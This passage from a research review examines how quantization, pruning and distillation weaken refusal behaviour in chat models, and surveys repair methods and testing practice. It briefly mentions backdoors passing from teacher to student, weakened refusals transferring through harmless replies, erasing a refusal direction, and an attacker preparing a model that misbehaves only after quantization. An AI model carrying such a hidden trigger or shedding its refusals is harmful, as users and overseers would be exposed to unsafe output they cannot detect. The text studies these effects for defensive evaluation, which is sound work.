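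*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values, and that rounding pushes the model out of that range. To help separate the explanations, researchers could count how many changed weights round to a new value, which *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls the bin-change fraction.

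Zhang and colleagues also tried larger training steps, restricted to the parts of the model most relevant to the targeted text. With these steps, one method's score after 4-bit rounding for reproducing Harry Potter books word for word fell from 75.6 to 16.4. This supports the idea that the size of the changes matters, but the larger steps also damaged other abilities. With another method, the model's score on factual questions fell to zero. Rounding doesn't bring back forgotten material with every method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a method called RMU showed no such return at 4 bits.

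Something similar may have happened to refusals in a commercial model. Perplexity trained a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss politically sensitive topics that the original refused. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found ten groups of topics that the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's model refused and the 16-bit version did not. One commenter in an online discussion of the case suggested that the training changes were smaller than a rounding step, but nobody there tested this, and 8-bit steps are fairly small.

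If ordinary safety training also made very small changes to the weights, 4-bit rounding should push chat models back toward complying. Llama instead shifted away from complying, so this isn't a general rule.

### Does rounding destroy a fragile safety part?

Each model refused more with one of the two changes, the real rounding error or its reverse, and less with the other. If refusal depended on a delicate part that any disturbance would break, both changes should have reduced refusals. In these two models, rounding is better understood as pushing the decision toward or away from refusal than as removing a safeguard.

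Rounding error could still act mainly through a few components. Kaya altered errors across the whole network, so the results don't show which weights were responsible. A researcher could add the actual rounding error only to the safety-critical weights that Wei and colleagues' method selects, then, in a second version of the model, add errors of the same size to an equal number of other weights. If the first version reproduced most of the shift and the second didn't, refusal would depend on the safety-critical weights even though rounding hadn't destroyed them.

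The evidence for a vulnerable part is better for rounding activations than for rounding weights. Attention heads store two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token, and rounding these saves memory in long conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) found that rounding them to 4 bits made Mistral-7B comply with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused, while perplexity rose by only 3%.

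They trace this to positions in the lists, called channels, that share a rounding scale. If one channel reaches 70 and the steps are 10 apart, a channel that carries information about refusal but never exceeds 4 will always round to zero. Giving each channel its own scale in the most sensitive layer prevented over 70% of the lost refusals in some models, including Mistral-7B, but only 30–70% in others. Separate scales also make the total error smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the error falls.

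Pruning could delete a safety part even if rounding doesn't, because it removes weights outright. Chhabra and Khalili didn't compare their pruned copies with random changes of the same size, so their results can't show whether pruning deleted such a part.

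## Distillation experiments: what the student model loses

Unlike pruning and quantization, distillation trains a second model and leaves the original intact. If the student lacks a behavior, training either failed to teach it or removed it.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the usual training objective in roughly this form:

student's loss = average over training prompts x of D(teacher's output on x, student's output on x)

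Here D measures how much two outputs differ. If the training prompts include no harmful requests, a student that answers every harmful request can have the same loss as one that refuses them all. If they include only a few, those requests have little effect on the average loss, just as rare cases have little effect on a part's average importance score. For example, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* reports that most existing backdoors fail to pass from teacher to student because their trigger words seldom occur in ordinary text.

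In the chat-model experiments below, however, the student already refuses harmful requests before distillation, so the experiments test whether distillation weakens those refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers, without a teacher) can also weaken them, as it did in Wei and colleagues' Llama model. To attribute a loss to distillation, researchers need to fine-tune the same student on the same data without a teacher and compare the result with the distilled student.

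### Unequal accuracy in image classifiers

In *Teacher's pet*, an early study of rare classes, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) included a control of this kind. They trained each image classifier twice, once on the correct labels alone and once with a teacher of the same size. The table shows how the distilled student's accuracy differed from that of the classifier trained on labels alone, in percentage points. In the uneven data sets, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

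| Training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | +0.4 | −2.6 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | +1.9 | +2.5 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst one) |

As with pruning, a good average can hide losses in some classes. But rarity doesn't predict these losses well. The worst class improved in the uneven version of CIFAR-10, while the worst classes declined in ImageNet, where class sizes are roughly similar. The ImageNet decline amounted to only about 13 more mistakes on 500 test images. In the uneven version of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst ten classes was only 2.3% without a teacher, so distillation could not lower it much.

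The effect also occurs outside image classification and neural networks. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Researchers trace the losses to the teacher's confident mistakes. They sorted the classes in an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher.

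To test whether the teacher's errors contribute to the student's losses, researchers made the student rely less on the teacher and more on the correct labels for classes the teacher handled badly. This raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. In the ordinary version of CIFAR-100, randomly reassigning these adjustments among the classes removed the benefit. These results are good evidence that the teacher's errors contribute to the losses.

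### What students copy from their teachers

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, examined how much a student learns from its teacher. They trained over 4,000 small models on images, sounds and text. Their two controls were a model trained without a teacher and a student whose "teacher" gave every possible answer the same probability and so conveyed no information.

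The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate student, probably because its equal probabilities discourage overconfidence. In one image experiment, the student's accuracy was 64.0% without a teacher, at most 64.4% with a real one, and 65.7% with the uninformative one. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the student has learned the teacher's behavior.

When students did become more like their teachers, agreement rose more on the teachers' errors than on their correct answers. In a small text model, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points on items the teacher got wrong, but by a little over 2 points on items it got right.

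The training objective helps explain why. With a weight α on the teacher and 1 − α on the correct label, the gradient for a wrong answer's logit is

student's probability − α × teacher's probability

Suppose α, the weight on the teacher's predictions, is 0.9 and the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 40%. Training on that item pushes the student toward 36%, where the gradient is zero. Training on the correct label alone would push it toward 0%. Because the labels already teach the right answers, much of what the teacher adds comes from where its predictions differ from the labels.

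Part of the imbalance may arise because agreement on the teacher's correct answers had less room to rise. Two models that both answer correctly must agree, so this agreement is high even without distillation. Suppose distillation raises agreement from 90% to 92% on the teacher's correct answers and from 60% to 70% on its errors. The gains are 2 and 10 percentage points, but distillation has removed similar shares of the disagreements, 20% and 25%.

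A separate experiment shows more directly that students can copy a specific error. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a text model to write "tha" in place of "the". On ordinary text, students that relied heavily on this teacher wrote "tha" 436 times on average. Models trained without a teacher wrote it 106 times, as did students that gave the teacher a weight of only 0.1. None of these models could refuse a request, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to safety behavior.

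### Chat models distilled on harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,400 ordinary instructions and answers to distill three student chat models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each student learned from a larger teacher in the same family. Half of the training loss came from the written answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

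The researchers formatted the training prompts in two ways. One used a chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The other used plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". All the main safety tests used the chat template, as a deployed assistant normally would.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each student complied with after training in the chat format. The fine-tuned students trained on the same data without a teacher.

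| Student and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation made every student less safe, but fine-tuning alone did slightly more damage in three of the six comparisons and about half as much in a fourth. Distillation was most clearly worse for Llama on HarmBench, where the distilled student complied 17 points more often than the fine-tuned one. That gap shrank to 4 points when training used either of two other measures of the difference between teacher and student, with the distilled Llama complying with about 26.5% of requests. With the same two measures, the distilled Gemma complied with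 41.3% and 38.1% of requests on SORRY-Bench, less than the fine-tuned version. The study provides stronger evidence that training on harmless data weakens refusals than that learning from a teacher weakens them further.

Plain formatting usually did less damage. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to only 19.2%, and Qwen's barely changed on either test. Llama was an exception on HarmBench, where its compliance still rose to 29.8%. With plain formatting, the students also improved less at following ordinary instructions.

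Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their results suggest that the combination matters most. When only the student used the chat template, Gemma complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, close to its original rate. This is surprising because half of the training loss in that run presumably came from ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format, which alone had raised compliance to 53.2%.

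The teachers may have become less safe before distillation began. One of the study's tables describes them as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B in the chat format raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the teachers' refusals were already weaker, the students might have inherited some of that weakness even from harmless prompts.

All the runs used low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add to them the product of small trained matrices. Training every weight could have a larger or smaller effect.

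### Traces of a weakened teacher in harmless replies

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that a teacher's weakness can spread to students through its replies to harmless prompts. They weakened refusals in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained students on the models' replies to such prompts. For comparison, they trained other students on the unmodified models' replies to the same prompts.

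The students of unmodified teachers complied with 2% and 6% of 100 harmful requests, almost the same as the teachers' 1% and 4%. The students of the most heavily weakened teachers complied with 33% and 60%. Both groups of students were trained with the same procedure and prompts, so fine-tuning in general can't explain this difference.

A student can therefore learn more than the behavior that the training prompts bring out. A harmless reply can carry information about how the teacher would handle a harmful request, perhaps through its tone or lack of warnings. The effect isn't always strong, since a Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%.

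Konig and colleagues didn't test teachers with random internal changes of the same size, so general damage to the teacher might have a similar effect. They also expect the effect to occur only when the teacher and student come from the same model family.

Their comparison students also show that training on harmless text can leave refusals mostly intact. These students learned from replies written by an unmodified model of the same kind, so their behavior presumably had to change little. The answers in Budathoki and colleagues' training data were in a different style, which may be one reason their students changed more.

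Students don't copy every trait. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher altered to refuse almost everything passed on safer behavior to its students without making them over-refuse.

### Learning refusals from a safer teacher

If a lack of harmful training prompts were the whole problem, adding thousands of them with safe replies should solve it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with about 28,000 prompts from a safety test set in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the replies, and three smaller chat models learned to imitate them. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to only 3.1%. The students generally became less safe:

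| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was not statistically significant across repeated runs, but the other two increases were. Training all of Gemma's weights still raised unsafe replies to 19.8%, so low-rank adapters did not cause its large increase.

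Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that many of o1-mini's replies were not simple refusals. A judge model classified a third of them as "boundary" replies, such as a careful discussion of a controversial event. A student might learn from these to engage with a sensitive topic without learning where to stop. When trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally. Gemma still became less safe, but by less than half as much as before. This is the best-supported explanation, although the simple refusals were also a smaller and more uniform data set. The researchers didn't report over-refusal rates, so the safer students may just have learned to refuse more of everything.

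Zhang and colleagues' second suggestion, which they didn't test, is that students amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses. Mason-Williams and colleagues' results make this plausible. One test would be to remove o1-mini's unsafe replies from the training data and repeat the experiment.

The third possible explanation is forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. All three students got worse at grade-school math, with Llama's score falling from 70.4% to 62.6%. But training Llama on simple refusals lowered its score slightly more, to 61.5%, and made it much safer than the original. General forgetting alone therefore can't explain the loss of safety.

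Some of Qwen's increase in unsafe replies may come from a gain in ability, because a reply has to be coherent to be harmful. Before training, 87% of its replies to Swahili prompts were incoherent or irrelevant. That share fell after training, while the share of unsafe replies rose.

This experiment compares the trained students only with the untouched originals, so unlike the other experiments with reported comparisons above, it has no control that separates the effects of distillation from those of fine-tuning. The distinction is also small here, since imitating a teacher's written replies is ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a model. Training the students on their own original refusals to the same prompts would show whether o1-mini's replies caused the damage.

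### Lost behavior and lost components

When a student model loses a behavior, we learn little about which parts of the teacher produced that behavior, because a component in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Even if the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, any of the changes made during training could cause a loss of refusals.

The adapter experiments go further than Wei and colleagues' test with frozen weights, because refusal weakened even though none of the original weights changed. Turning off the adapters would restore the original model exactly.

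Budathoki and colleagues recomputed each student's refusal direction to see whether the activations had changed. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation in the chat format, and 0.97 or more after distillation in plain text. Yet the plain-text Llama student, with a similarity of 0.97, complied with far more HarmBench requests than the original model did. A model can therefore keep its refusal direction and still refuse less often, as Kadadekar also found in quantized models.

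The students could still use their altered directions to refuse. In a small test with 40 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in the chat-format Gemma student and from 20% to 55% in the Qwen student. The Llama result is hard to interpret because erasing the direction made many replies incoherent. At least in Gemma and Qwen, distillation seems to have weakened or redirected refusal without destroying the mechanism behind it.

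Researchers could find out whether particular weights matter by repeating the test suggested for rounding errors, but letting the adapters change only the safety-critical weights. They could then compare the result with that of same-size changes to other weights.

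## Repair experiments: protecting or restoring safety during compression

A repair experiment is the reverse of a removal experiment. Researchers protect or restore chosen weights in a compressed model and check whether refusals survive. If refusals survive, and treating an equally large random set of weights the same way helps much less, refusal depends on the chosen weights.

The random control set is essential because protecting any weights reduces the damage. If quantization spares a random 60% of the weights, about 60% of the squared rounding error disappears, whatever those weights do. Three of the studies below select weights to protect, retrain or restore, but none included this control. The other two change what compression optimizes rather than keeping a chosen set of weights intact.

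### Keeping selected weights at higher precision

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, keep some weights at 16 bits while AWQ rounds the rest to 4. To choose them, they compute the gradient of the loss for each weight on 128 examples, square it and average. They do this for harmful requests from AdvBench and for ordinary instructions, then subtract:

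safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β · sensitivity on ordinary instructions

They usually set β to 1. They compute a fairness score in a similar way from pairs of stereotyped and opposite sentences, add the two scores, and protect the top 60% of weights.

That is a large share. The protected model needs 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight on average, more than the two dynamic 8-bit methods in the same study, which already stayed close to the original on most tests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply:

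| Model and test | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Do-Not-Answer | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Do-Not-Answer | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do-Not-Answer | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-7B, HEx-PHI | 9.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HEx-PHI | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HEx-PHI | 12.7% | 14.0% | 10.0% |

AWQ did little damage on these tests, so there was little to repair. The clearest case is Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, where protection undid about half of the rise. Llama became safer than the original model, which is odd because protection only moves the compressed model's weights closer to the original's.

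The largest gains were on harmful requests in Korean and Arabic. In Korean, 15% of the original Llama model's replies were safe, compared with 10% with AWQ and 66% with protection. But 58% of the original model's Korean replies were nonsensical or irrelevant, and only 26% were unsafe. Making every unsafe reply safe would have raised the safe share to only about 42%, so much of the gain must come from fewer nonsensical or irrelevant replies. A difference in prompts or generation settings could also explain a result so far above the original's.

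Protection did not clearly reduce the models' ordinary abilities. In a test of instruction following, two of the three protected models scored slightly higher than they did with plain AWQ, and one scored slightly lower.

The strongest baseline ranks weights by SNIP instead. In Llama, SNIP gave fewer harmful replies than the other ranking on Do-Not-Answer and more on HEx-PHI, whether the researchers protected 60%, 40% or 20% of the weights. The results may be this similar because the choice of weights matters little, or because the two rankings select many of the same weights.

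Al Hakim and colleagues ran one control for fairness, in Gemma. They reversed the score and protected the 60% of weights that mattered most for ordinary text relative to stereotypes. Gemma then chose the stereotyped sentence 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% under plain AWQ. A neutral result would be 50%. With 2,122 items, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

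*Q-resafe* includes a similar experiment that keeps the weights with the highest SNIP scores at 16 bits. With random sampling at temperature 0.95, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful replies to 29.8% of requests originally, 37.1% after 4-bit AWQ and 30.6% with protection. The corresponding rates for Gemma-7B were 9.4%, 15.2% and 9.8%. Protection removed nearly all of the increase in both models, but the default setting again protects 60% of the weights.

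Rounding error also seems unlikely to have caused the damage. AWQ at 8 bits raised Llama's rate to 35.5%, almost as much as at 4 bits, although 8-bit rounding steps are about 18 times smaller.

### Retraining a quantized model

The main method in *Q-resafe* trains the model after quantization. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts, and the method labels the original's replies as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. It then selects the weights with the highest SNIP scores, updating the selection every 1,000 steps. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train low-rank adapters that make the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones, and a mask restricts the training to the selected weights. Finally, it rounds the changes to the quantized format and adds them to the model.

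These results are for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat, trained on harmless conversations. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and scored 6.65 out of 10 for conversation.

| Share of weights patched | Harmful compliance | Conversation score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
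| All | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Patching every weight, which requires no selection, worked at least as well as any other setting, although the paper concludes that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. Patching the top 20% removed 28 of the 41 points that patching could remove, and a random 20% might have done the same. The proven benefit of selection is speed. Ordinary DPO, the strongest baseline, reached almost the same compliance rates (1.5% against 1.6% for one quantization method, and 2.4% for both with another) but took three to eight times as long.

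Even with a random control, retraining would be weaker evidence than protection, because training can teach a model to refuse through weights that compression never damaged. The 42% starting point also matches the study's result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model as well as rounding its weights, so the patch may mostly undo the effects of fine-tuning.

Harmful compliance fell sharply even though the training prompts were harmless. This fits Konig and colleagues' finding that replies to harmless prompts can carry information about how a teacher handles harmful ones.

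### Restoring a few pruned weights

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restored far fewer weights. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, after pruning had removed half the weights in the language part.

They first use Zhou and colleagues' ablation method to find the few attention heads that most affect the model's activations on harmful prompts. They then score each weight in those heads twice, once on harmful prompts paired with refusals and once on ordinary prompts paired with answers. They restore a pruned weight to its original value if it scores high on refusals and at least moderately on ordinary answers.

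The table shows results for pruning with Wanda. The figures for harmful replies are averages over two safety tests, and the ordinary scores are averages over two tests of image understanding.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, pruned | Harmful, repaired | Ordinary score, pruned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 88.6 → 88.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 76.1 → 77.3 |
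| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 65.2 → 64.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 65.0 → 64.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.8% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 70.7 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 67.4 → 65.4 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the method restored 2 of every million pruned weights, or several thousand in total, and recovered 27% of the lost safety. It restored at most about 180 per million in any model. It seems unlikely that restoring several thousand random weights would recover as much, but this would have been an easy control to run.

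In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring whole heads meant restoring 650 times as many weights as restoring only the selected ones. On one test, 9.4% of replies were harmful with whole heads restored, compared with 9.0% with only the selected weights restored. That is a difference of two replies out of 500, which doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that some of the other weights harm safety. It does suggest that the other weights in those heads add little.

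The selected weights may not be specific to safety, though. When Wanda removed 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights instead of half, the repair raised the ordinary score from 48.2 to 63.4 but lowered harmful replies only from 27.1% to 25.6%. The restored weights evidently mattered a great deal for that model's general ability. The selection rule makes this likely, since it only picks weights with some importance for ordinary answers.

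Changing the pruning method can also reduce harmful replies more than the repair does. Qwen2.5-VL pruned with SparseGPT gave harmful replies 3.1% of the time without any repair, compared with 11.0% for the version pruned with Wanda and then repaired. The SparseGPT version's ordinary score was about one point lower.

In text-only models, the repair reduced harmful replies to 100 AdvBench requests from 6 to 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 19 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama gave 4 before pruning. Its accuracy on yes/no questions was 82.2% both before and after pruning, so that test did not show the increase in harmful replies. It also would not have shown the collapse in math performance that von Rad and colleagues found after pruning the same model with Wanda.

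### Changing what compression optimizes

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, object that patching a quantized model requires extra data and gives up some of the efficiency of quantization. They instead change the objective of a method that rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, this method rescales and rotates each layer's weights and applies the reverse operation to its inputs. These changes don't affect the layer's output before rounding, but a good choice of rotation makes the rounding error less harmful.

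To choose the rotations, they compare the quantized model with the original chat model and with the base model from which developers trained it:

loss = distance from chat model − α · distance from base model

The distances are KL divergences, which measure how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first covers the 500 next tokens with the highest probabilities under the chat model. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models' predictions differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and use 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful prompts. The method affects all the rounded weights, so it doesn't identify which ones matter for safety.

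Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on SafetyBench before quantization, and afterward scored 57.5% with the strongest existing method and 60.1% with the new loss. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks was about the same for both methods, and perplexity rose from 8.29 to 8.41. The gains over the strongest existing method were smaller for Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points), and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

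Kharinaev and colleagues' Llama model scored the same on SafetyBench with and without its refusal direction, so SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal. Wee and colleagues also report the more relevant result that their Qwen2-7B build resisted AdvBench attacks better than the builds they compared it with.

The loss can also favor a quantized model that moves further from the base model than the chat model did. Neither this loss nor a simpler version is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, although Wee and colleagues argue that the simpler version is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in the base model and 90% and 10% in the chat model. With α at 0.75, the loss is −0.38 if the quantized model matches the chat model and −1.07 if it gives 99% and 1%. If safety training made refusals more likely, the loss could therefore be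 lower for a model that refuses more than the chat model.

*Debias-SparseGPT* changes how SparseGPT chooses which weights to prune. SparseGPT scores each weight by how much removing it would change a layer's output. Debias-SparseGPT runs the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. Its score also counts how much removing the weight would change the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights block by block and adjusts the remaining weights as SparseGPT does.

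If we ignore correlations between inputs, a weight w whose input is a on one sentence and b on the other has a score proportional to

w² · (a² + b² + 2(a − b)²)

For example, suppose one weight of size 1 has an input of 3 on both sentences, and a second weight of size 1 has an input of 3 on one sentence and 0 on the other. Without the last term, they score 18 and 9, so the second weight is removed first. Adding the term changes the scores to 18 and 27, so the first weight is removed before the second.

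At the setting that removes one weight in four, the method made models more likely to answer "not stated" when a question about two people had no answer:

| Model | Original | SparseGPT | Wanda | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 35.6% | 42.0% | 60.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.4% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 74.4% |

Perplexity and exam scores stayed close to SparseGPT's. But ordinary pruning had already raised Llama's score, so the new method had no loss to repair there. The new method made the model twice as likely as the original to withhold an answer. On BBQ, however, Llama's score fell from 76.4% to 67.1% with SparseGPT and recovered to 70.7% with the new method.

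### Adding refusals to the calibration data

A simpler remedy is to include harmful requests and refusals in the calibration data. Suppose Wanda can keep only one of two weights that feed the same output. Weight O has size 0.05, and its input is 1 on every token. Weight R has size 0.20, but its input is 1 only in the refusal examples and 0 elsewhere. If those examples supply a fraction p of the n tokens, the scores are

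O: 0.05 · √n  R: 0.20 · √(pn)

At p = 0.001, R scores about 0.006√n and Wanda removes it. R scores higher than O when √p exceeds 0.25, or p exceeds 1/16. In the standard sample of 128 equally long passages, this requires at least nine refusal examples.

The examples should contain refusals as well as requests, since some weights may be active only while the model writes a refusal. For scores based on the loss, such as SNIP, the reply also determines what the score measures. If a harmful request were paired with a harmful answer, the score would measure a weight's importance for complying.

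Dhoka and colleagues' pruned models lost many refusals even though the calibration data included harmful requests. But the study had no matching pruned models calibrated without such requests, so including them may have helped somewhat.

*Q-resafe* tested the opposite of the remedy by compressing with data that paired ten harmful requests with harmful answers. After AQLM compression to 4 bits, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 77.4% of harmful requests, compared with 18.5% when the data was harmless. However, AQLM as used there also fine-tunes the model, and fine-tuning the uncompressed model on ten harmful examples raised its compliance to 50%. Much of the effect therefore probably came from training rather than from compression preserving different information.

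### Benchmark tuning, over-refusal and unlisted behaviors

Some repairs may work less well outside the tests used to develop them. The repair of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral recovered all of the lost safety with one cutoff for selecting safety weights, but only 54% with a looser cutoff on the same tests. Wee and colleagues' method scored 58.1% on SafetyBench with α at 0.5, 60.1% at 0.75 and 59.0% at 1, compared with 58.0% for an ordinary KL objective. Much of the reported gain could come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

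The studies partly address this concern by selecting weights on one data set and testing on others. Al Hakim and colleagues did so for refusals but acknowledge that they didn't test advanced jailbreaks. In their text-only experiments, Li and colleagues used different requests for selection and testing, but both sets came from AdvBench and were similar in style.

None of the three studies that select weights measured over-refusal, which is a more basic gap. Good scores on general conversation are only partly reassuring, because few ordinary prompts resemble harmful ones. Testing for over-refusal is especially important because Llama's rate of harmful replies was unusually low after weight protection.

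Repairs that start from a list of harmful requests also can't be expected to protect a rare behavior that isn't on the list, and could make its loss more likely. If a pruning method must remove half of the weights, then for every weight it keeps for refusals, it must remove another that might matter for an uncommon language or a rare medical question. Restoring a few extra weights avoids this problem but makes the model slightly larger.

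The contrastive loss is a partial answer because it compares the chat model with its base model and needs no list. In principle, it can preserve anything that chat training changed. But it can only detect differences that appear in the calibration text, and the two models may differ mostly in style on Wikipedia passages.

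## Tests that would detect the loss

Someone has to check that the finished model still refuses what the original refused, whether the developer used one of these repairs or ordinary compression. Comparing the two models directly can show this in a way that perplexity and average accuracy can't, if the developer chooses the build and the prompts carefully and scores the replies accurately.

### The build, the prompts and the replies

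The developer should test the exact build that users will run, because another build made with the same method may behave differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ quantization on four models and two tests, using the same five random samples of calibration text from one collection for each method. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the method that scored higher depended on the sample. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

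Software and settings can also change test scores. Singh scored one set of replies to math problems with two different rules for finding the final answer, and accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. The developer should therefore test the original and the build in the same software, with the same chat template, temperature and scoring rules.

Both models should answer the same prompts, so that a difficult prompt counts equally for both. Singh found public leaderboard entries in which the original and the quantized model had answered different questions.

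The test should include some prompts unlike any used for calibration or repair. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a question and picks one of several named options. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its choices on questions like those in its training data, but 21.4% on public exam questions. Laya was close to guessing on the exam questions, so thin margins between its top options probably explain much of the gap. A chat model may be similarly unsure about an unusual request. If so, a test with only familiar prompts would understate the damage.

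Tests should report results separately for each rare behavior, including refusals of direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and requests in less common languages. If a build's refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points in a category that supplies 50 of 1,000 prompts, that drop lowers the overall rate by only one point. Harmless requests that look harmful also need a separate result, because otherwise a build that has become more cautious about everything can look safer than the original.

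The tests should have models write open-ended replies. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but they can miss even a total loss of refusal, as happened when Kharinaev and colleagues erased a model's refusal direction and its SafetyBench score stayed the same.

### Checking the judge

A judge model can label thousands of replies cheaply, but people should label a sample for each behavior because the judge may be less reliable for some behaviors than for others. Kadadekar's two judge models agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions about stereotypes, 91.1% of replies to harmful requests and only 73.8% of answers to questions that tested truthfulness.

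High agreement can be misleading when most replies are harmless. In one of the three models in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the judge agreed with Kaya's own labels on 90% of replies. But two labelers who each call 88% of replies harmless would agree about 79% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

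The judge achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance, since (0.90 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) is about 0.52.

Errors like these usually shrink a real change. Suppose a judge catches half of all harmful replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies rises from 20% to 30%, the measured rate rises from 13.2% to 17.8%, or 4.6 points instead of 10. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models. If compression changes the wording of refusals, those rates may differ between the models, and the results may show a change that never happened.

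The people labeling replies shouldn't know which model wrote them. They should also check some pairs of replies that the judge gave the same label, because the judge can miss a change.

### Using an 8-bit build to measure noise

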